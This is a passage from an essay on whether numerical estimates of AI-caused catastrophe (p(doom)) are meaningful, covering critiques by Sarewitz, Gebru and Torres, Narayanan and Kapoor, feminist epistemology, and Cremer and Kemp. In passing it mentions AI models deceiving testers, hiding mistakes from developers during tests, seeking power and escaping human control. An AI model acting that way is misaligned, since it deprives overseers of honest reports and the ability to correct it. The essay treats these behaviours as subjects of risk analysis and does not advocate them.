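Recht also draws on an argument that more research can prolong a political dispute. *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (Sarewitz, 2004) illustrates it with the 2000 US presidential election, which came down to Florida. The state's certified count put George W. Bush ahead by 537 votes, but it left out more than 175,000 ballots that seemed to show votes for several candidates or for none. Sarewitz imagines handing the count to a team of disinterested experts. Statisticians would model voting machine errors, psychologists would study confusing ballots, and materials scientists would study how the punched paper behaves. Even if all this work were sound, the experts would still have to decide what counts as a valid vote. An unofficial recount sponsored by the *Miami Herald* found that either candidate could have won, depending on the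 criteria. The courts ended the dispute in 36 days without establishing the true tally.

Sarewitz argues that nature is complicated enough for different disciplines to find accurate facts that support opposing positions, which he calls an "excess of objectivity". He assumes that scientists do what they say they do, and does not claim that they are biased or that facts are social constructions. When people disagree about values, new research gives each side more facts to cite. Sarewitz concludes that political institutions have to deal openly with the conflict over values before science can help much.

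Sarewitz was not discussing AI, but his argument is plausible when applied to it. A machine-learning researcher can point to models that deceive their testers, an economist can point to how slowly firms adopt new technology, and a historian can point to arms treaties that held. They may all be right. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament provides some evidence that exchanging such facts doesn't produce agreement. The organisers reported that few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others, and a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite both findings in "AI as Normal Technology".

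No procedure can settle whether an AI system will escape human control, and in this respect the comparison with Florida fails. A court can settle who is president because being president is partly a matter of having won by the accepted procedure. Even if a society first resolved its conflict over values, it would still need to know something about the danger.

Sarewitz is also a doubtful ally for anyone who wants to build on situated knowledge. Lövbrand and Öberg (2005), in *Comment on "How science makes environmental controversies worse"*, called for a philosophical discussion of the "situated and provisional" nature of knowledge. Sarewitz and Pielke (2005), in *Response to Lövbrand and Öberg*, agreed that nobody can cleanly separate facts from values in such disputes, but thought that acknowledging this "does not get us very far toward practical alternatives".

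### Forecasts that help to bring about what they predict

Recht's most distinctive charge is against *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues. It traces AI progress in detail to two alternative endings, one of which is human extinction. Recht argues that such scenarios come from conversations with engineers and speeches by executives and investors. He calls them "design documents, not forecasts", because the predictions also serve as performance targets for companies with trillions of dollars to spend.

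If Recht is right, the predictions about what AI will be able to do become more believable, even if they serve the interests of the companies they describe. Companies with enough money and staff often hit their targets, and Recht himself stresses how much well-funded engineers can change the world to fit their plans.

The charge does more damage to the forecasters' reputation for foresight. Their admirers point to how much they have already got right, but if they succeeded by knowing what the companies intended to build, their record is little evidence of how well they can predict a loss of control, which no company plans to build. Recht does write that technologists want a machine god that will kill people or keep them as pets, but he offers no evidence that anyone at these companies wants the killing. The forecasters plainly do not want it. In July 2026 Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*,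 called the current course a "really scary status quo", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). He and his co-authors urged the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown".

People can help bring about a future even if they fear it, as Saffron Huang, who works on the effects of AI on society, discusses in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. She compares forecasting with venture capital, where excitement about a technology attracts money that then helps it win the market. She worries that *AI 2027* makes events look inevitable and so discourages the readers who could change them. Kokotajlo told her that he didn't want a self-fulfilling prophecy, but that he didn't expect to influence events that much. Huang thinks he underrates his influence. He also told her that policy recommendations would make more sense once people understood where things were heading by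 default.

A forecast that affects its own outcome can still be accurate if the forecaster allows for the effect. If governments do more when a published estimate is more alarming, the true chance of catastrophe might be 12% minus 0.4 times the published figure. A forecaster who publishes 12% will then be wrong, because the true chance falls to 7.2%. The accurate forecast is about 8.6%, because publishing that figure makes the true chance match it. If alarm instead speeds up a race between countries, the true chance might be 4% plus half the published figure, and the accurate forecast would be 8%. In practice nobody knows how strongly the world would respond, or even in which direction.

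A forecaster can avoid part of this problem by giving separate probabilities for separate courses of action, such as a race and a negotiated slowdown. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about AI, wants something similar. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he complains that people trade such numbers to signal their identity, and says that the useful quantity is "action-conditional doom". He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Yudkowsky himself considers doom close to certain, so a person can object to p(doom) and still think the danger is serious.

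### The ideology behind the question

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, object to the worldview behind the estimates. Their 2024 paper introduced scholars to the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They regard these as overlapping movements that share a hope of surpassing human limits through technology. According to DAIR's summary of the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace the drive to build AGI to Anglo-American eugenics and argue that eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement. They also accuse AGI's builders of using the language of safety to evade accountability.

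In the paper's abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres also argue that engineers can evaluate a system that has a specific application, but that undefined systems like AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". They take this as a reason to question whether anyone should build AGI. The same problem counts against reassuring estimates at least as much as alarming ones.

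In a 2023 conversation published by Truthdig as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres says that "doomers" and "accelerationists", who want to develop AI as fast as possible, imagine much the same utopia. Torres says they differ mainly in their "probability estimates" that AGI will kill everybody. But if people who share an ideology can put the danger near zero or near 100%, the ideology does not determine the figure. It may explain why they all consider the question important. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, doubts that the label explains even this much, because the people grouped under it disagree deeply.

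Gebru recalls in the same conversation that the person who first explained the case for working on AI risk to her said even a minuscule chance of a superintelligence destroying humanity outweighed everything else, because so many people might live in the future. Torres examines this reasoning in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that 10^58 digital people could one day exist. Even a one in 10^30 chance of losing that future would mean an expected loss of 10^28 lives, so almost any probability above zero leads to the same conclusion. Torres points out that one could use the same reasoning to argue that nobody should sneeze, in case sneezing destroys the universe.

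That is a strong objection to arguments from tiny probabilities, but it does not apply to someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 10%. With roughly eight billion people now alive, a 10% chance means 800 million expected deaths, which is alarming even without counting digital people.

Torres also criticises the definition of existential risk that Bostrom and others use, because it treats the loss of a high-technology future as a catastrophe. Torres notes that the literature gives almost no attention to what Muslims, feminists or disabled people might want from the future. This is the closest these critics come to standpoint theory. But the criticism concerns which outcomes count as disasters, and Torres accepts that literal extinction would be terrible on anyone's view. They say that whether to worry about extinction depends on how plausible it is, and that nobody has given a plausible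 account of how an AGI could kill everyone. That is a judgement about likelihood, and it needs evidence about AI just as the estimates it opposes do.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, object to the calculations more directly. In this position paper for AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making, they accuse longtermists of false precision. They argue that expected-value reasoning ideally uses frequencies from repeated trials, such as coin flips, whereas surveys about AGI collect personal judgements. They are right about the surveys, but the version of expected-value reasoning that Leonard Savage published in 1954 was built for personal judgements, so using them is not a mistake in itself.

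Their argument about values is better. Nobody knows how to measure dignity or justice on the same scale as trillions of future lives, so the values that are hardest to count tend to get less weight, even though nobody has shown that they matter less. The philosopher Alice Crary (2023) has similarly called longtermists' emphasis on existential dangers "theoretically unjustified and morally damaging".

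Loi and colleagues also suspect that longtermists overlook disasters with complicated causes. For instance, human rights violations might erode democracy and leave governments unable to cooperate against a later threat to humanity. They consider this a "comparably plausible pathway" to the collapse of civilisation, although they say that the suspected bias needs empirical study. But calling two pathways comparably plausible compares their probabilities, even without figures. If Loi and colleagues are right, forecasters should add the neglected pathway to their estimates, as Carlsmith could have added a permanent dictatorship. AlgorithmWatch is open to borrowing forecasting methods, so long as quantification does not lead people to neglect justice and autonomy.

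### No past cases, no theory and no way to check

The methodological argument is against the figures themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective estimates of extinction risk "feelings dressed up as numbers". Forecasters have looked for a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases, in animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

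Forecasters can sometimes do without past cases. Scientists can estimate the chance that an asteroid will end civilisation, although nobody has witnessed such an impact. They have observed thousands of small impacts, which show how quickly the frequency falls as the energy rises. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. AI forecasters have no comparable theory. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. A good record on elections or wars would not show which of these experts to believe, partly because a forecaster could have such a record and still exaggerate the chance of very rare events.

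Calling the figure a personal credence does not solve the problem. The Cosmos Institute essay cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that every interpretation of probability faces the reference-class problem for one-off events. Human extinction caused by AI could be classed as a new technology going wrong or as a species dying out, and the choice changes the figure, as the choice of trial did with Laplace's rule. The essay also cites the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people can calculate the odds, and uncertainty, where they can't. On this view, p(doom) presents an uncertainty as if it were a risk.

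None of these premises depends on who the forecaster is. If the forecaster were a farmer in Bangladesh, a data worker in Kenya or the isolated observer in Davidson's model instead of Hubinger, there would still be no past cases to count. Narayanan and Kapoor do suggest that belief in AI's power draws people into AI research, and that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to AI safety. But they use these observations about the forecasters' social world to argue that the estimates may be too high. Their case that the estimates are unreliable would be the same even if the forecasters had nothing in common. By the same reasoning, recruiting forecasters from neglected groups would not make the figures any more reliable.

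### Unknown is not the same as low

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought Narayanan and Kapoor's article had many good parts but treated an unknowable probability as if it were a very low one. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and are "helpful even if the risk is negligible". Byrnes asked why the policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high.

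Invented figures can illustrate his point. Suppose one argument puts the risk at 20%, another puts it at 0.1%, and you are unsure which to trust. If you give them equal weight, your own estimate is about 10%. If you reject both, you go back to whatever estimate you held before you heard them, which may be high or low. The lack of past disasters doesn't help you settle on a number either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal observes that a trend based on deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a very low chance of extinction. But such a trend would describe current systems, while the concern is about future ones.

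Byrnes also complained that the article discusses biases that could raise people's estimates but ignores those that could lower them, such as academics' fear of looking foolish. Narayanan and Kapoor had addressed this in a note. They find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive, and they set them aside because advocates of restricting people's freedom use high estimates. In their view, those advocates bear the burden of proof.

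That is a reasonable principle of government, but governments do not always apply it. A drug company must show that a new medicine is safe before selling it. Whether the law should treat advanced AI more like a medicine or more like a book, which needs no such proof, is a political question. The answer would determine who must produce the evidence, but it would not change the probability of catastrophe.

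### The number nobody states

Defenders of forecasting reply that a government that refuses to use a number will act on one anyway. Suppose that pausing AI development for a year would do a thousandth as much harm as a catastrophe and would prevent one in ten catastrophes. On these invented figures, the pause is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%. A government that weighs harms against benefits and rejects the pause is acting as if the chance were lower, even if no official has given a number.

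Not every decision depends on a hidden probability. A government might reject the pause because it thinks it has no right to stop lawful research. Gebru and Torres can oppose AGI because of the harm its builders already do, without any view on extinction. But Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a claim about probabilities. They also have some sense of the scale. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, they wrote that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which would put the upper limit at around 0.015%.

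The Cosmos Institute essay answers that governments pay for pandemic preparedness without a headline figure for the chance of the next pandemic. They can fund several approaches at once, start with cheap, easily reversed measures, and set limits on observable harms. This works well when the measures are cheap. Paying for independent tests of AI models may be worthwhile whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% or 20%. A long halt to AI development would cost so much that the decision could depend on which figure is closer to the truth, and spreading money across several projects would not settle it.

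Replacing the number with a word does not remove this difficulty. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support. Because nobody can prove or disprove such futures, they propose judging how plausible each one is by examining the assumptions behind it. This is a good way to find weak arguments, but a regulator would still have to decide how plausible a catastrophe must be to justify an expensive rule.

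### Bad evidence and bad uses of evidence

The political argument and most of the ideological one apply as much to asteroids as to AI, and even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that scientists can estimate asteroid risk. Officials could use a sound asteroid estimate to shut the public out of decisions about planetary defence, and a longtermist could multiply it by trillions of future lives until it outweighed every other concern. If these arguments are right, nobody should let a probability alone decide what to do, but they cannot show that a probability is wrong or that a citizen should ignore it when deciding what to support.

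The methodological argument does distinguish AI from asteroids, but its proponents disagree about how much it rules out. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using forecasts of AI catastrophe in public policy, but not to making them as academic work or to help private decision makers. They accept that better evidence could in theory change their minds. The Cosmos Institute essay goes further, arguing that an estimate is uninformative about the world unless we can correct it against what happens. If that is right, every estimate of the risk of extinction from AI is uninformative, including 0.015%, and we have no more basis for calling the risk negligible than for calling it high.

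This stronger claim looks overstated. The essay accepts that researchers can test whether particular training methods produce deceptive models and whether safety techniques keep working under new conditions, but it denies that any model connects such findings to the chance of extinction. Carlsmith's six premises are at least a rough attempt to make that connection. If years of tests found no tendency to seek power in highly capable systems, a credence of 65% in his fourth premise would be hard to defend, and so would any total that depended on it. Such evidence can make some estimates untenable without identifying a single correct one. A government could then work with a range, and could at least identify measures worth taking at both ends of it.

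## The case for widening who takes part

A government that works with a range of estimates depends on the forecasters who supply it. If they all overlook the same thing, the truth may lie outside their range, however careful each of them is. Some critics therefore want more kinds of people to take part in forecasting, which they think would produce better estimates. Their arguments come partly from feminist philosophy of science and partly from scholars of existential risk and science policy who do not use standpoint theory.

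### Assumptions that everyone shares

In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, Harding (1993) tried to explain why biologists and social scientists had produced sexist results while following the accepted methods of their fields. Some had been careless, but she thought more care would not have been enough. When several teams repeat an experiment, a prejudice that only one team holds tends to show up as a difference in its results, but a prejudice they all share produces no such difference, so nobody has a reason to look for it. The usual methods also begin too late, because they govern how scientists test a hypothesis after they have already chosen the problem and defined its main concepts.

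Harding's remedy was strong objectivity, which requires researchers to study themselves and their community as critically as they study their subject, and to look for the social causes of their own beliefs, including those they consider true. She doubted that they could do this well from inside that community, so she told them to start from the lives of people it has marginalised. In an example she takes from Dorothy Smith, men in offices can spend their days on abstract ideas because others, mostly women, feed and wash people and clean the places where they live and work. A sociologist who starts from the office may never notice that this is work, while one who starts from the women's lives will soon ask why it falls mainly to them and how that arrangement affects the economy and the state.

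In this procedure, researchers draw their questions from marginalised lives but often have to look elsewhere for answers, such as to the conduct of officials whose policies shape those lives. Researchers need not be marginalised themselves. Harding pointed out that Hegel could think about slavery from the slave's side though he was not a slave. She expected researchers from dominant groups to listen closely, learn other people's history and work with them as partners. Even then, she regarded starting from marginalised lives as necessary but not sufficient for objectivity.

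A forecasting panel could follow Harding's procedure, though she was not writing about AI forecasts. Suppose twenty forecasters consider Carlsmith's second premise, that there will be strong incentives to build powerful AI systems that make and carry out plans. They all put the probability at about 80% because they treat commercial and military competition as a fact of nature. Comparing their answers would not reveal this shared assumption, and averaging them would not remove any error it causes. An organiser who followed Harding would begin by asking how the forecasters came to be on the panel, who pays them and what they have all read.

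The organiser might then start from the life of a worker in Nairobi who labels training data for an AI company. From that position, the incentives may look less inevitable, since particular people set the wages, wrote the contracts and decided who could refuse. The worker may have no opinion about superintelligence, and the panel would still have to study companies and governments to find out how strong the incentives are. But it would now also ask how strong they would be under different laws, and it might replace its single figure of 80% with several.

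### Longino's conditions for useful criticism

The philosopher Helen Longino reaches a similar conclusion without giving marginalised people a special place. She starts from the premise that observations support a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions, so people with different assumptions can draw opposite conclusions from the same observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from sixteenth-century astronomy. If the Earth moves, nearby stars should seem to shift position over the year, but nobody could see this shift. Astronomers who thought the Earth stood still took this as confirmation, while those who thought it moved concluded that the stars were very far away.

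AI forecasters face the same gap between evidence and conclusion. If a model hides a mistake from its developers during a test, the result is alarming to forecasters who assume that more capable models will hide things better, but mildly reassuring to those who assume that developers who find such habits early will learn to remove them. Forecasters cannot tell from the result which assumption is right.

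In Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, the safeguard against personal preference is criticism between people with different points of view. She sets four conditions that a community must meet for this criticism to work:

- Venues: there are recognised places to criticise evidence, methods and assumptions.
- Uptake: the community's beliefs change over time in response to criticism, so that it does more than tolerate dissent.
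- Shared standards: members judge claims by public standards, which people can also criticise.
- Tempered equality of authority: agreement does not come from political or economic power or from shutting people out, though expertise still counts.

The reviews of Carlsmith's report show how these conditions might apply to forecasting. Open Philanthropy provided a venue by publishing the reviews, and it set a standard by asking for a probability on each premise. Soares objected to that standard, and Longino's third condition requires a community to hear such objections. Equality was the weakest condition, because the foundation employed Carlsmith, chose the reviewers and funded much of the field to which some of them belonged. That doesn't show that any reviewer held back, but it gave the foundation a good deal of power over the discussion.

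Uptake of criticism is harder to judge. Few participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament changed their minds, which may be a failure of uptake or may mean that they heard only weak objections. Publishing the main criticisms alongside each forecaster's reasons for accepting or rejecting them could help settle this. A median forecast alone doesn't show whether participants answered one another.

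Equality in Longino's sense requires including people, but it does not give everyone the same authority on every subject. A hospital nurse might know more than a machine-learning engineer about how wards would cope if their software failed, but far less about training a model. Lee and Schunn explain that Longino attributes degrees of objectivity to communities and their procedures, not to individuals. On this account, one person's p(doom) posted on social media may be honest and well informed, but it cannot be objective until other people have had the chance to criticise it.

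A community can satisfy all four conditions internally and still have a blind spot. Longino, in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, warns that good internal criticism may strengthen a shared assumption, because the assumption survives every round of criticism. She suggests that communities open themselves to criticism from outside. If outsiders show that an assumption is optional, the community can keep it but should acknowledge that it could be wrong and become less confident. For a forecaster, this might mean giving a wider range without moving its centre.

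Longino and Harding would invite different outsiders. Longino would welcome an economist who studies how slowly firms adopt new technology, because the economist could expose an assumption about the speed of change. Harding would worry that the economist, who is outside the AI safety community but not socially marginalised, shares the engineers' assumptions about whose lives matter. Longino has objected that standpoint theory has no non-circular way of deciding whose standpoint is better. Her own approach avoids that problem, but it gives an organiser with twenty places to fill less guidance on which outsiders to choose.

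### Whose catastrophe counts

The most direct call to widen participation in existential risk research came from inside the field. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) warned that the field's methods might be increasing the danger. At the time, Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They later revised the argument as a book chapter of the same title (Cremer and Kemp, 2024). They draw on democratic theory and disaster research, and do not present their case as standpoint theory.

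Cremer and Kemp criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs. Transhumanism is the belief that there is value in developing enhanced or artificial beings whose lives could be better than ours. Total utilitarianism is the belief that we should maximise total well-being, which favours creating a great many happy people. Strong longtermism is the belief that, in at least some situations, we ought to choose whatever is best for the far future. Cremer and Kemp say that the field was founded on this approach and is still dominated by it, although they acknowledge that many writers accept only parts of it.

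Cremer and Kemp find these values in Nick Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, which Torres also criticised. It includes failure to reach "technological maturity" as well as extinction. They point out that this puts a nuclear war that kills everyone in the same category as a future in which people live fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology. They suspect that most people would not group the two together.

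Cremer and Kemp offer little evidence about what most people think. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Neither survey measured public opinion, and Cremer and Kemp call for more research on it. They concede that an unrepresentative view may be correct, but argue that a field which speaks for all of humanity takes a risk by relying on one.

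Toby Ord's definition looks more neutral because it refers only to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" to work out what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell what threatens our potential without some idea of what that potential is. They add that readers can allow for Bostrom's values because he states them openly, whereas even the author of an abstract definition may not notice the values in it.

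This reply works better for some outcomes than for others. Cremer and Kemp agree that people with very different values would want to avoid extinction, so forecasters do not need a long reflection before studying it. But if AI systems held all the power and looked after people comfortably, for example, some would call that a catastrophe and others might accept it. A p(doom) covering "extinction or something comparably bad" therefore depends on who decides what is comparably bad.

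Cremer and Kemp therefore propose to study the likelihood of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of human extinction and of different kinds of society. Carlsmith's calculation can be separated in this way by leaving out his sixth premise, that humanity permanently losing power would be an existential catastrophe. His other five credences multiply to 5.4%. Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed sharply about the sixth premise, but they could discuss the 5.4% without first agreeing on how bad the outcome would be.

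The separation can only be partial. Removing the sixth premise still leaves the trillion-dollar threshold in the fourth, and Harding and Longino would expect to find more assumptions elsewhere. Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis will always be partly subjective, so they also ask researchers to state their moral and empirical assumptions openly.

Another of their reforms would broaden what forecasters study. Disaster researchers study the hazard, how vulnerable and exposed people are, and what harm the response might do. A flood kills more people where the houses are weak and the roads out are blocked. Forecasters of AI catastrophe could likewise ask how much damage a hostile system could do if hospitals and power grids could run without software. Cremer and Kemp stress the risks of the response because fear of disaster can excuse harsh measures. They cite a study of natural disasters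 that found more people died where governments had used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster.

They also accuse the field of treating technological progress as unstoppable. Ord considered AI the largest existential risk of the next century, yet they say he recommended research on safe AI instead of delaying or halting development. As a counterexample, they cite the 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed further research. The accusation is dated, since the *AI 2027* team is now among those who want a slowdown. But treating progress as unstoppable is still a good example of an assumption that a whole community can share for years and that affects both its forecasts and its advice.

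Finally, they propose bringing people with different values and beliefs into the field and putting its policy recommendations before assemblies of ordinary citizens. They expect this to improve judgement as well as fairness, and to restrain extreme proposals.

Cremer and Kemp call expected value a useful theoretical tool in many settings, but they warn against relying on it where the probabilities are tiny and poorly known, as they often are for existential risks. They also doubt that anyone can check the accuracy of Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century, and note that the media often misreport it as the chance of extinction. Still, they want scientists to study what contributes to the probability of extinction, and they expect a more diverse field to make more accurate predictions.

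### Pluralism and humility

Other researchers took up part of this programme after a workshop in May 2023. Eighteen people signed the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman, Beard and colleagues, 2023), committing themselves to a field with more methods, values and kinds of people. They included Anders Sandberg, a prominent transhumanist, and David Thorstad, one of Carlsmith's most sceptical reviewers. The signatories disagreed about many things, including how important it is to produce probabilistic forecasts.

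The signatories mainly argue that evidence about existential risk is too sparse to justify a single approach, so the field should pursue several. They also expect disagreement to produce ideas that nobody would have had alone, and a broader community to find more political allies. Since they are unsure which ethical theory is right, they do not want one theory to decide everything. They admit that all this would take time and money, cause more conflict and make it harder to agree on priorities. They also want the power to fund research to be spread more widely, which would require a few donors to give some of it up.

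One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the signatories were asking for selective diversity. He wrote that if differences are a strength, the field should also want more Trump supporters and more people who favour a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and he doubted that the signatories wanted either. Another commenter warned that the loudest unorthodox groups might crowd out the quieter ones.

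Harding has an answer to the first complaint, though it may not satisfy the commenter. She wants researchers to start from the lives of people whom a society has pushed to its margins, whatever opinions those people hold, rather than gather a cross-section of opinion. The signatories cannot use this answer as easily because they appeal to differences in general. If they want a plurality of values, they need to say which values they would leave out and why.

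Sheila Jasanoff, whom Recht followed on the politics of numbers, starts from the needs of governments. She calls predictive methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis "technologies of hubris" because they encourage officials to feel in control of things they barely understand. Such methods can become very precise about the wrong problem. Toxicologists, for instance, refined their tests of single chemicals while ordinary people were breathing and eating many chemicals at once. In *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff proposes that governments also use methods for thinking about what they do not know, focused on framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning.

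Each of these leads to a question that somebody could put to an AI forecast, although Jasanoff was not writing about one:

- Framing: why ask for the chance of extinction by 2100, and not the chance that a few companies gain permanent control over everyone else?
- Vulnerability: who would suffer first if AI systems failed or turned hostile, and what makes those people easier to harm?
- Distribution: who gains from building the systems, and who bears the risk?
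- Learning: after an accident, who decides what it meant, and would the people who caused it be able to call it a success for their safety measures?

The answers to some of these questions could change a forecaster's probabilities, even though none of the answers is itself a probability. A forecaster who expects companies to explain accidents away should put less weight on early warnings, and so might raise their credence in Carlsmith's fifth premise. The question about distribution is different, because no probability can settle whether one group may expose another to danger for its own gain. Jasanoff has also written that when science falls short, policy must rest on prudence and concern for the vulnerable.

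### Framing, estimating and deciding

People can take part in a forecast in several ways, and the argument for including them differs for each. They can help frame the question by choosing which outcomes count, what period to cover and which past cases to use for comparison. They can estimate the probability once the question is framed. They can also help decide what to do, including how much evidence is enough when a mistake would harm some people more than others.

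A person from a police state who noticed that Carlsmith had left out permanent dictatorships would help frame the question, even with no idea how likely such an outcome is. A specialist in AI-controlled weapons might then be better at estimating that likelihood. Neither would have a special right to decide whether a country should accept the risk.

Harding's argument applies most clearly to framing, since she draws research questions from marginalised lives. Longino's applies to estimating as well, because she wants outsiders to criticise the assumptions that connect evidence to conclusions. Cremer and Kemp want wider participation at every stage, but their argument for a public say in decisions needs the fewest assumptions. It assumes only that citizens will bear the consequences, not that they know anything special about AI. The argument holds even if the experts have an excellent record,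 because being right about a risk does not give them the authority to impose it.

One objection to wider participation is that a field may specialise. People who care most about birds run bird charities, and nobody asks them to represent the whole population. Likewise, a small group with an unusual concern for the far future could dominate one small field while other groups dominate the rest, and each would have more influence over what it cares about most. Longtermists can add that future people have no vote today, so a field that gives them extra weight corrects a failure of democracy.

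Cremer and Kemp reply that these researchers do more than pursue a private interest. The researchers' ideas have reached the British government and a report by the UN Secretary-General. A defender could answer that legislators hear from many other people before they act, so dominating a research field does not mean dominating the law. That is a fair point about how decisions are made but a weaker one about how the problem is framed, because a parliament that receives a probability for one definition of catastrophe has no comparable figure for the definitions that nobody studied.

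Inclusion can also be token. Suppose a panel has twenty members from the usual circles and adds three outsiders, who all give much higher estimates than anyone else. Counting from the lowest answer, the median moves from halfway between the tenth and eleventh to the twelfth. If the original members mostly agreed, the reported median will hardly change. The organisers can then advertise a more diverse panel even though its result is almost the same.

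It would make more sense to bring outsiders in before anyone has fixed the question than to add enough of them to move the median. Their estimates may be no better, but one good point made early can change what the whole panel is estimating. Organisers could also publish which suggestions led to changes and explain why they rejected the others. Futerman and his co-signatories write that inclusion cannot happen only on the terms of people who already have privilege.

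The more serious objection is about expertise: a panel that represents humanity better may know less about the systems it is supposed to judge. Levisohn (2001), in *Inclusion and Objectivity*, introduces Longino's theory with a case that shows the danger. Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, publicly doubted the mainstream view that HIV causes AIDS, which drew attention to a few dissident researchers who rejected it. They complained that the establishment would not listen, but they were wrong, and people died because the government was slow to provide treatment.

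American AIDS activists were also outsiders who challenged the establishment, and they did much better. In the 1980s many of them taught themselves the relevant science. They told researchers that patients who feared getting a placebo were sharing their pills, which spoiled the trials' comparison between drug and placebo. Although the researchers were the experts in virology, the activists knew how patients were behaving, and they helped change how scientists ran the trials.

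Longino's conditions allow for both cases. Uptake requires scientists to answer criticism, but they may reject it if it fails to meet public standards, as the denial of HIV's role did. The activists met those standards by pointing to a flaw that any researcher would recognise. Sound and unsound criticism are easier to tell apart with AIDS than with human extinction, however, because doctors could see which patients lived. A forecasting panel might have to judge a critic's argument without any results to check it against.

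The value of a wider panel also depends on what the panel needs to know. If it is estimating how likely a trained model is to seek power, most citizens have little to add, and giving them equal weight could make the estimate worse. But Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises depend largely on how institutions behave. An engineer who has spent ten years training models may know less about institutional behavior than a power-station operator or a civil servant who has worked through an emergency.

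## The case for keeping the numbers

A power-station operator who joins a forecasting panel may change what the panel asks, but defenders of numerical forecasts say she should still put a number on how likely she thinks a disaster is. They argue that a credence cannot be what Haraway calls a god trick, because it is openly one person's belief, and that a number makes it easier for others to show that the forecaster was wrong. In Valentine's post, an imagined rationalist tells critics of a 20% estimate that a probability is just a report of the speaker's "own epistemic state". The theory behind this defence dates from the 1920s and 1930s, so treating it as a reply to Haraway is a reconstruction.

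### Belief measured by betting

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, when most theorists regarded probability as either a frequency or a logical relation between evidence and conclusion. Ramsey treated it as the strength of a person's belief and proposed measuring it by what the person would bet on being right. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, independently developed a similar theory a few years later.

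Bets also give people a reason to keep their credences in line with the rules of probability. Suppose Ann will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains tomorrow, and 60p for another worth £1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker can sell her both for £1.20, and exactly one will pay out, so she loses 20p whatever the weather. She loses because her credences in rain and in no rain add up to 120%. De Finetti proved that anyone whose credences break the rules can be sold a set of bets that is certain to lose money. He thought credences only had to be consistent to be rational, and later wrote that probability "does not exist", meaning that there is no true chance in the world for a forecaster to discover.

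De Finetti had therefore given up the view from nowhere half a century before Haraway called it the god trick. But he left no grounds for preferring one consistent forecaster to another, and Haraway insisted that some views are better than others. Ramsey came closer to providing the standard she wanted. If someone tends to believe that yellow toadstools are poisonous, he held, the best strength for this belief is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are poisonous. On this view a forecaster can be consistent and still have bad habits of belief, but detecting them requires observing many similar cases.

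Nobody could collect on a correct bet on extinction, so when the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made such a bet in 2017, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 upfront. Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. Doubling the money in thirteen years is a return of only about 5.5% a year. Someone who thought the risk was zero might have taken Yudkowsky's side as a fairly ordinary loan, so the bet is weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's credence than its terms suggest.

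### Two priors and the same evidence

A rule named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century minister, governs how consistent people change their minds. It is simplest in terms of odds. A credence of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and a credence of 30% is odds of 3 to 7. When new evidence arrives:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a safety test gives a worrying result that had a 60% chance of occurring if a catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if not, which makes the likelihood ratio 3. A sceptic who began at 1% moves to odds of 3 to 99, or about 3%, while a pessimist who began at 30% moves to odds of 9 to 7, or about 56%.

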